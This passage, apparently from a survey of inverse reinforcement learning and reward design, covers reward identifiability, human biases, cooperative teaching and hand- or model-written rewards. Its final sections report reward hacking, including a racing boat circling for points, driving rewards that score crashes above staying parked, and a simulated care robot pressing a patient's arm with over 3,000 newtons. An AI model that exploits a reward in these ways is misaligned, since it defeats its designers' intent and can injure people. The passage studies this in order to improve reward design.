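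Once the robot matches the expert, the classifier scores both green pairs ½. The reward is then the same for everything the robot does, so it would be no use in another house. Saving an earlier classifier wouldn't help, because its scores depend on how often the expert and the robot visited each pair, which in turn depends on the old wiring. This is why Rawat and Rust consider GAIL's reward unsuitable for predicting behaviour in a changed environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL recovers no reward function.

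### AIRL: separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to extract a portable reward from the same kind of contest. Their method, AIRL, gives the classifier a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the robot's current policy, and g and h are neural networks. g is meant to learn the reward, and h to account for the shaping. During training, the robot's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), so the robot maximises f plus the entropy of its choices.

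When the robot matches the expert, D is ½ again. But in AIRL this means that exp f equals π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action rather than a constant. As Kang points out, one could get these probabilities by counting the expert's actions, so what AIRL adds depends on whether it splits f into g and h correctly.

In the house, with an expert who presses green 71 per cent of the time, f has to be −0.34 for green and −1.24 for red. That gives four equations:

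g(A) + 0.9h(B) − h(A) = −0.34

g(A) + 0.9h(A) − h(A) = −1.24

g(B) + 0.9h(B) − h(B) = −0.34

g(B) + 0.9h(A) − h(B) = −1.24

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h(B) − h(A) = 1. Subtracting the second from the third then gives g(B) − g(A) = 1, which is the true difference between the rooms. An agent that maximises g will therefore still press the correct button after the buttons are rewired. If g could also depend on the button, however, another solution would be g = −0.34 for green, g = −1.24 for red and h = 0, which again favours pressing green.

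Kang proves that AIRL finds the true reward, up to a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so do g and h.
- Each action has a certain outcome. Otherwise f varies with the state that happens to come next, while the expert's probabilities don't. Even if f only has to be right on average, some shaping can escape notice. Suppose one action always leads to room C, and the other leads to D or E with equal probability. A potential for C halfway between those of D and E makes the two actions look alike.
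- A chain of links, as defined above, connects all the states, and the agent can enter every state from somewhere.
- Training reaches the exact equilibrium, in which nothing distinguishes the robot from the expert.

The original paper stated the condition about links less precisely, and Cao and colleagues note that on some readings it isn't sufficient. They give the example of a world with only one action and random outcomes. All the states may be linked, but the agent never has a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its preferences.

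Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". They learned a reward from a healthy ant, disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The damaged ant developed a crawling gait and scored 130.3 by the true reward. A policy trained with GAIL on the healthy ant scored −58.8 on the damaged one.

That comparison gives AIRL an advantage, because only its ant practised with the damaged body. A second test, in a maze, isolates the effect of the reward better. The researchers changed the maze after the reward had been learned, and only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. As in the green button example, but now with continuous movement, rewards that could also depend on the action encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked.

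Rawat and Rust say the assumption that reward depends only on the state is rarely plausible in economics, because people care about what they do as well as where they end up. The same goes for many household tasks, where the action affects effort, speed and whether coffee gets spilled.

### Watching the expert under other conditions

Another remedy is to collect different data, such as recordings of the noisy expert before and after the rewiring. The expert chooses green 71 per cent of the time at first and red 71 per cent of the time afterwards, whereas an expert that simply liked green would favour it both times. Solving for all four rewards shows that the only ones that fit both recordings don't depend on the button and make room B worth exactly 1 more than room A.

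Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough in general if their dynamics differ sufficiently, and they give an exact test for this. They also warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities will cause large errors in the reward, even if the equations have a unique solution in theory.

A difference in patience, like a difference in dynamics, can reveal which reward a person has. Someone with the same tastes but a γ of 0.5 would press green only 62 per cent of the time if they cared about the room, but still 71 per cent if they just liked the button.

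A deadline can also help distinguish these rewards. Suppose the expert knows that the next press is the last and that nothing after it counts. An expert who pressed green only to be in B now presses each button half the time, while a person who likes green presses it as often as before. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in a single environment can determine the reward up to a constant if the deadline and the reward at the end are known, the reward does not change over time, and the actions are varied enough.

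#### Letting the learner set the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that encounters the same person in many tasks. It splits the reward into a part that the person brings to every task and a part that is specific to each task. The learner knows the task's part and has to infer the person's. In parking, for example, the task's reward might be for getting into the space, while the person also cares about not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

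If the learner may design the tasks, it can narrow down the rewards of all states at once. In every state, the person chooses between staying there for ever, for a known payment on top of the state's own reward, and moving to a reference state worth 0. If they stay, the reward plus the payment must be at least 0, and if they leave, it must be at most 0. The learner changes the payment in each new task so that each demonstration halves the range in which the reward can lie. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven demonstrations locate the reward of every state to within 0.01, no matter how many states there are.

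A perfect demonstrator's ordinary behaviour makes it impossible to tell a mild dislike from an extreme one. The payments also solve this problem of scale by providing a known unit. But each of the seven demonstrations has to show what the person does from every state, and few real environments can be rearranged like this.

If the tasks simply arrive, the learner may never identify the reward. It can still limit its mistakes. Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Whenever the resulting policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, which rules out half of the ellipsoid. The number of such mistakes is at most

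2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of unknown weights. For 15 weights and an ε of 0.1 this comes to about 2,400, which is a lot of corrections to ask of anyone. Some dependence on d is unavoidable, since they also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than a number proportional to d log(1/ε).

### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists usually settle the ambiguity with an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward they already know. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, which had a known cost. Behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, and the anchors supply it. Kang recovers the rewards by first using the action probabilities to find how much better or worse each action is than the anchor. A Bellman equation that involves only the anchor actions then gives the value of every state, and subtracting the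 discounted future value from each action's Q-value leaves its reward.

Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues (2026) combined anchors with AIRL to study people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. Lee and colleagues included the chapter text in the state. Readers can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. This let them separate readers' enjoyment of the current episode from their hope of better ones to come, and then predict how readers would respond to different paywalls.

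Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous. The house example shows that both descriptions are accurate. Suppose an economist assumes that pressing red is worth 0 in both rooms. The method then infers that green is worth 0.9 in both rooms. These rewards reproduce the expert's choices perfectly but fail after the rewiring. With the correct anchors, 0 for red in A and 1 for red in B, the method recovers the true rewards. But to choose those anchors, the economist would already have to know how much better it is to be in B, and couldn't detect a wrong guess from the recordings.

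Using a statistical criterion to choose one reward from the set does not remove the ambiguity either. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use least squares to pick one compatible reward and prove how accurately a learner can estimate it. They state explicitly that the ambiguity remains.

### Choosing which dynamics to observe

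If varied dynamics are the most dependable source of information, and demonstrations are expensive, the choice of dynamics for each demonstration matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making that choice. A robotics laboratory might use it to decide which weights and surfaces to set up for an operator's next demonstration.

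The method treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. For each available set of dynamics, it calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in the weights. Changes that amount to shaping have no effect on behaviour, so demonstrations under those dynamics can't reveal them. The method first uses each of the available dynamics in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the dynamics for the next demonstration, choosing those that would add the most information where earlier demonstrations provided the least.

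Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and that this rate doesn't depend on how many sets of dynamics are available. For dynamics outside the available collection, there may be an additional loss that more demonstrations cannot reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal.

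They tested this on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a collection of ten dynamics, or from just one of the ten, then tested it on 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100. In the "even" collections, all ten dynamics differed from each other by similar amounts, while in the "uneven" ones some were nearly identical and others differed more from the rest.

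| Method | Dynamics observed | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | Chosen from ten | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | Chosen from ten | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRL, taking each in turn | All ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| RIME, which imitates without a reward | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |

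IRL did worse than plain copying when it had only one set of dynamics to learn from, which is evidence against the idea that a reward is inherently the more transferable description of a task. The features in this test covered actions as well as states, so the learner could reward the equivalent of a green button. In the even collections, most of the improvement came from seeing several dynamics, and RIME got much of it without inferring any reward. Inferring one helped further, but only when the demonstrations were varied enough to identify it.

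Choosing the dynamics mattered most when the collection was uneven. In another test, with 100 random mazes, active choice without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often selected mazes where walls blocked off every goal. An expert that cannot reach any goal moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good.

The proof covers only the version with a warm-up, although the version without one did better. The tests were small and used an expert who followed the assumed model exactly and a reward that was linear in known features. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works on a real robot.

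### Predictions that survive

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, so a learner can make them without knowing which reward is true. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who establish this for several classes of prediction. For the entropy-regularised model, the shaping formula shows why some of these predictions stay the same.

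Predictions about a known charge or payment are safe as long as the dynamics stay the same. Suppose that each press of the green button now costs 0.5. Green's advantage falls from 0.9 to 0.4 under both the true reward and the "press green" reward, so the person should press green 60 per cent of the time under either one. The charge also makes someone who starts in a given room worse off by the same amount under both rewards, because the potential is the same before and after the charge and cancels out.

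Removing an option is also safe, as long as the others still lead to the same places. In the earlier example of a house with three rooms, a perfect demonstrator always went to B, so we couldn't tell which room they would choose if B were locked. If a demonstrator occasionally goes to A or C instead, the ratio between those visits shows which of the two they would favour.

Using a learned reward under new dynamics is safe only if all the rewards compatible with the observed behaviour lead to the same optimal behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues (2022) proved that observing behaviour in several sufficiently different environments can guarantee this, even when the reward itself remains uncertain.

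A learner cannot answer other questions from recordings in a single environment, such as how much better off the person is in B than in A. The difference is 1 under the true reward and 0 under the shaped one. It also cannot predict what the person would do if B became half as pleasant, because one of the rewards that fit their behaviour perfectly implies that B was never pleasant.

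## Demonstrators who make mistakes

People forget things, misjudge risks and put off work they care about. A learner that takes all of their behaviour at face value will mistake these failings for wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the problem by splitting a person into a reward R and a *planner* p. The planner is the rule that turns the reward into a policy:

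π = p(R)

A perfect planner p returns the best policy for the reward R. A human planner also includes false beliefs, habits, impatience and everything else that affects how people act on what they want. Behaviour is therefore evidence about p and R together, so a learner has to assume something about p to infer R.

### Boltzmann rationality as a model of people

Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator plans perfectly. Bayesian IRL allows for errors by modelling people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Here β, which replaces the earlier α, measures how reliably a person picks the best action.

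This model handles random errors well because they average out over many recordings, but the more often a person repeats a systematic error, the more the model treats it as a preference. Suppose the laptop on the table is broken, so the straight route is now better by 1, but the person still carries the coffee round it out of habit. If β is 1, the model gives a 27 per cent chance of a detour on any morning, but only about two chances in a million of ten detours in a row. After ten mornings, the learner will be almost certain that the person prefers the detour.

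Economists, as Rawat and Rust describe, use the same formula but attribute the randomness to private knowledge instead of mistakes. A driver who takes the longer road may have made a mistake or may have heard about roadworks. A robot should correct the mistake and copy the informed choice, but the formula is the same for both.

### Many planners fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a learner could learn if it assumed nothing about the planner. They gave it every other advantage, including perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. The coffee cup example shows the difficulty, because at least three explanations fit the person's detour.

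| Planner | Reward | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest return | R: −5 for nearness to the laptop, −1 for each step in transit | Take the cup round the laptop |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest return | −R: +5 for nearness, +1 for each step in transit | Hold the cup over the laptop for as long as it can |
| Indifferent: takes the detour whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |

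Recordings from other kitchens don't resolve this ambiguity. A change in the dynamics could reveal the true reward when the ambiguity came from potential shaping, but here it can't. If someone moves the laptop, a rational person with reward R and an anti-rational person with reward −R both go round it in its new place.

Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. A robot that doesn't know which reward is correct can therefore do very badly. Whatever policy it follows, its loss under at least one of the possible rewards is at least half of the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

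Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here:

1. The complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.
2. Any planner and reward that fit can be used to compute the policy, by running the planner on the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
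3. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a useless pair, such as the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. Two minus signs turn any fitting pair into its opposite, so the true reward and its exact negative are about equally simple.
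5. The right pair is probably more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are.

Steps 2 to 4 hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Step 5 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. An account of a person's planner would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that cultures and individuals disagree about what is rational, so the policy alone can't settle the question.

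Step 5 is the easiest to doubt, because the shortest description of what a person does may be an account of what they want and how they plan. But even then, the right pair would only be as simple as the useless ones, and by step 4 it would still be only as simple as its opposite.

### Assumptions that could settle it

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation, called *normative assumptions*. One example is that people usually do better than if they were trying to fail. The Boltzmann model makes this assumption by requiring β to be positive. In a choice between two complete routes, reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability the same.

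Knowledge of how people plan can also help. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone with nine days to finish a tedious task. The work has a cost of 1, and finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. This person does it on the last day. They compared two learners:

- One learner assumed that the person was rational apart from random noise. After six days it was very confident that the person valued finishing the task less than the cost of the work. When the person did the work after all, the estimate returned almost to where it had started, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to noise.
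- The other learner also considered *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern in which people give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards. It never became confident that the person didn't care.

A third kind of helpful evidence is how the person reached their decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. To do this with a brain, they would first have to find out what its signals mean.

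### The easy goal inference problem

In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015), Christiano imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The problem is then to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this version easy because it removes the problems of limited data and slow computers, but he considers it wide open.

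A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces their behaviour, including their mistakes. This is enough for a robot that only has to match an expert. To do better than the expert, the robot needs a model of the errors to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. Improving predictive accuracy can't guide the search for this model of errors, because an accurate model of the person predicts the errors too.

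Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. This distinction seems fair, and it explains how IRL can succeed in Google Maps while the general problem remains unsolved.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can infer the wrong preferences when it makes mistaken assumptions about a person's knowledge, options or plans. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the learner may infer that they enjoy resetting passwords. A learner that wrongly believes a person could have moved a laptop may conclude that they like it where it is. According to *Partial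 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freedman and colleagues found that errors about the available options can be catastrophic.

Goals are especially hard to infer from long-term plans. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of days. A model with the right goal could reach 100 per cent, but a few small errors about how the person plans would bring it below 99. A learner that selects models by predictive accuracy would then choose the wrong goal.

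*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring goals. In its example, three people have goal 1 and six have goal 2. The model that predicts their behaviour better gives the data four times the probability that the other model does, but gives the people's true goals a lower joint probability, 0.125 against 0.148. The example depends on the learner assuming that both goals are equally common. If the learner used the correct proportions, with goal 2 twice as common, the model that predicts behaviour better would also give the true goals the higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.128.

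#### What counts as an action

IRL normally starts from a list of states and actions, which is easy to record for a driver whose car logs the steering wheel and pedals. Videos and books contain far more human behaviour but no such list, so someone first has to decide what the person did. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film of two pilots, in which a nod or a slight nudge of the controls may be an important action and the footage may skip forward in time.

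If someone attacks one of the pilots and the pilot hits back by reflex, the blow may reveal nothing about what the pilot values. Whether it does depends on what happened in the pilot's mind, which even a clear film doesn't show. A program that labels the blow as an action like any other treats it as evidence of the pilot's values, and more film would not correct that assumption.

### How much error each model tolerates

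No model of people will ever be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three standard models. Suppose the learner assumes that people turn rewards into policies by a rule f, while the real person follows a rule g. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at a reward R̂ that explains the person's behaviour:

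f(R̂) = g(R)

Skalse and Abate count f as robust to g if R̂ always has the same optimal policies as the true reward R.

For a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, they prove that this is the case exactly when the person's policy π = g(R) gives every action some probability and satisfies

argmax_a π(a | s) = argmax_a Q*(s, a) in every state s

The condition is that the actions the person takes most often must be the best ones. It doesn't matter how the remaining probability is divided among the mistakes. Someone who takes the better route on 60 per cent of mornings meets the condition, whatever they do on the others. The person who puts off a task until the last day does not meet it, because on most days their usual action is wrong.

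The table gives the results for all three models. Ranking all policies correctly is a stricter requirement, which matters if the robot can't carry out the best one.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must be right | Errors tolerated if the ranking of all policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | The ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are the most frequent | A wrong β |
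| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

None of the models is robust to wrong dynamics or, except in trivial cases, to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose it rather arbitrarily. Suppose a person eats a biscuit now instead of taking five steps to reach a cake. If their discount factor γ is 0.5, the cake could be worth up to 32 biscuits to them. A learner that assumes a γ of 0.9 will infer that the cake is worth at most 1.7 biscuits.

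These theorems require exactly the right optimal policies, so a reward that is wrong about one unimportant state counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results, but their 2022 paper doesn't prove this.

A systematic bias can even help a learner that knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so the learner can't infer anything about the rewards from their behaviour. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one it is.

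### Learning the biases from data

A learner could try to infer the demonstrator's planner instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some of the simulated people were rational. Others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version, making 12 in all.

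The learner represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The researchers gave it 8,000 demonstrations and used one of two additional assumptions:

- *Some rewards are known.* The network learned how the person plans from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000.
- *The person is close to rational.* The network first learned to imitate simulated rational agents, and then adjusted its planner and its estimates of the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

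The researchers then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained networks on a fixed model of the person, and tried an exact planning algorithm that assumes near-optimal behaviour.

| Simulated person | Network, assumed rational | Network, assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, close to rational | Exact planner |
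|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Overconfident | 88 | 71 | 82 | 87 | 98 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Hyperbolic discounter who expects no change of mind, with noise | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |
| Average of all 12 | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the loss in performance from planning with an imprecise neural network, because the exact planner did about ten points better when the person was rational. Their full results are more favorable to learning than this suggests. The exact planner was better only for people who acted without noise, and it failed almost completely for some of the noisy ones.

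They also tried learning the planner and rewards together without starting from a rational planner. Planning with the resulting rewards earned only 3 per cent of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what a rational person would do after the walls of the grid had moved, with 72 per cent accuracy against 64 per cent or less for the others. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a learner with no assumption about rationality can predict behaviour well without knowing what the person wants.

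The experiment used very simple worlds and invented biases. It also relied on the assumption that a person plans the same way in every task, which is doubtful, since people have different habits for different tasks.

### Demonstrators who are trying to teach

Someone who knows that a robot is watching may do the task badly on purpose, to teach the robot. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the person has a reason to teach it.

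In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51.

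The pair does best when the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. This proves that an expert demonstration is not always the best one, even for a robot that expects expert demonstrations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated robot moving around a grid, with 500 random rewards. An expert's demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstration computed to teach the robot also visited the other good areas, and the robot did significantly better after seeing it. No people took part in the test. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* objects that real people may find it easier to do a task well than to work out what a robot would learn from each movement.

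#### Should the robot expect to be taught?

Milli and Dragan studied what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. Suppose the robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and the person walks on the pavement. A person who isn't teaching uses the pavement half the time even when grass is allowed, so a robot that started with even odds should lower the probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third. If grass were allowed, a teacher would have walked on it to show this, so a robot that assumes the person is teaching will conclude that grass is forbidden. It will often be wrong if the person was just walking.

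They prove a general ranking of the four combinations, from best to worst:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects it.
2. The person teaches, but the robot doesn't expect it.
3. The person doesn't teach, and the robot doesn't expect it.
4. The person doesn't teach, but the robot expects it.

If the robot has to guess whether a person is teaching, it is safer to assume they aren't. The proof assumes that each robot responds in the best way to the kind of person it expects, and that teaching helps even a robot that doesn't expect it.

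Data from 60 people supported this advice even more strongly. The participants moved through a grid in which tiles of each colour could be safe or lose them points. Some knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn a bonus from the learner's score. Even with these people, who were trying to teach, the robot that expected no teaching inferred the rewards at least as well as the robot that expected it. One reason may be that not all of them taught as the theory predicts. The teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of them.

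The person's behaviour may matter more than the robot's expectations about it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a simulated cooking task in which a person and a robot had to prepare the right recipe together. Averaged over four different robots, the pair succeeded in 94 per cent of cases when a rational person taught and 70 per cent when a rational person did not. Robots that expected rational teaching and robots that expected rational behaviour without teaching had almost the same average success rate, 77 and 76 per cent.

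### Ranked and poor demonstrations

If the demonstrations are poor but someone can rank them, the learner can look for a reward that explains the ranking. T-REX (2019) takes this approach. For two trajectories i and j with total rewards R_i and R_j, methods of this type assume that

P(i ranks above j) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

and adjust the reward until the observed rankings become as probable as possible. The same formula appears in the training of language models from people's comparisons.

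Suppose three people carry the coffee by equally long routes, with nearness totals of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.18, and an observer ranks them from worst to best in that order. The learner infers a negative weight on nearness. A robot with this reward may then do better than all three people by choosing a route that keeps completely clear of the laptop.

Rankings don't help when two people are equally good at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also point out that the theory behind ranking methods guarantees better performance but not recovery of the true reward. Their own method requires an upper limit ε on how far each person's return falls below the best possible return. It keeps every reward consistent with all these limits.

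A bad demonstration can add information that a good one lacks. In the cup example, let the transit weight be −1 and the nearness weight be −w. If we know that the detour is at most 0.5 worse than the best route, then w is at least 0.43. If we also know that the straight route is at most 3 worse than the best, then w is at most 5.3. A perfect demonstrator who always took the detour would have given us no upper limit on w.

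Kim and colleagues prove that additional demonstrators can only narrow the set of possible rewards. If the demonstrations cover enough different behaviour, the set can exclude every reward that is seriously wrong about the best policy, even if no demonstrator performed close to optimally. They also construct cases in which their method gets arbitrarily close to a correct answer, while a ranking method and a version of maximum-entropy IRL keep a fixed error.

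This works only if the limits are true. If the real nearness weight is −5, the straight route is 2.79 worse than the detour. If someone had declared that it was at most 1 worse, the learner would have concluded that w was at most 2.5 and ruled out the true reward. The recordings don't show how badly each person did, so someone who knows what the task is for has to supply that information.

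## Stating the goal directly, and combining statements with demonstrations

Someone who knows what a task is for can also just state the goal. Designers mostly do this by writing a reward, giving examples of the finished state, or giving an instruction in words. (People can also compare two attempts, and a computer can sometimes check an answer automatically, but those signals matter most in training language models.)

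### Writing the reward by hand

A hand-written reward is usually a formula or short program. Reinforcement learning can use it directly, so nobody has to demonstrate the task or even know how to do it. But the formula may measure the wrong thing.

The textbook example, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt. If a room contains 10 units of dirt and each unit collected earns a point, cleaning the room once earns 10 points. A machine that then dumps the dirt and collects it again five times earns 60 points in total, but the floor is no cleaner. Rewarding each clean square at each moment would remove this incentive, because dumping dirt would lose points.

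Trained agents do find such loopholes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites an example OpenAI described in 2016, in which a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, sum up the textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They checked 19 papers on driving by reinforcement learning and judged that 13 broke this rule. The rewards in those 13 included bonuses or penalties for a style of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. Potential shaping is a safe way to add such hints, but they studied eight of these papers closely and found that none had separated the hints from the true reward.

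They also compared leaving a car parked with crashing it halfway through a trip, which anyone would rank as worse. Seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation scored the crash higher. It is easy to write such a reward by accident. If a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 4 for a crash, a car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 5 − 4 = 1 point, while a parked car earns 0.

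Raising the penalty to 20 puts these two trips in the right order but still allows frequent crashes. A car that completes 60 per cent of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest has one crash every 20 kilometres, yet it would average 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 points, the same as staying parked. With this formula, driving becomes worthwhile when the number of kilometres per crash reaches the penalty, so a designer who wants a million kilometres per crash needs a penalty of a million.

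Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One reason for mild penalties is that, under harsh ones, a beginner that crashes constantly earns the most by not moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value during training.

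All eight research groups that explained how they had chosen their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the formula until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards this way and found that they fitted them too closely to the setting in which they tested them. The experts also tended to judge each state and action separately, although the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. For instance, 1 point for each step spent holding a cup near its destination and 10 for putting it down there seem sensible when judged separately, but if the task ends on delivery and there is no discounting, a robot earns more by holding the cup there for eleven steps than by putting it down immediately.

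### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over this trial and error. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes an early system, Eureka, in which GPT-4 wrote reward code and revised it after each round of training. Its rewards were as good as those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. In *Text2Touch* (2025), where a robot hand turns objects by touch, model-written rewards consistently outperformed the human-written one in simulation, with about a tenth as many variables and a quarter as many lines of code.

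*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems of this kind on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. In a typical search, the model writes eight rewards in each of five rounds, and a policy trains on each reward, for a total of 40. The rewards vary a lot in quality. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best reward led to 89 per cent success and the worst to none. The researchers also tested 30 refinements to the procedure, and only four clearly helped.

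Two of the researchers then watched videos of the trained robots. On the humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and they found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, whatever reward the language model had written. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

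A better search doesn't fix this, because someone still has to supply the score used to choose between rewards. More rounds didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's hand-written ones. Across 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. The policies still improved, which is expected when many rewards can produce similar behaviour.

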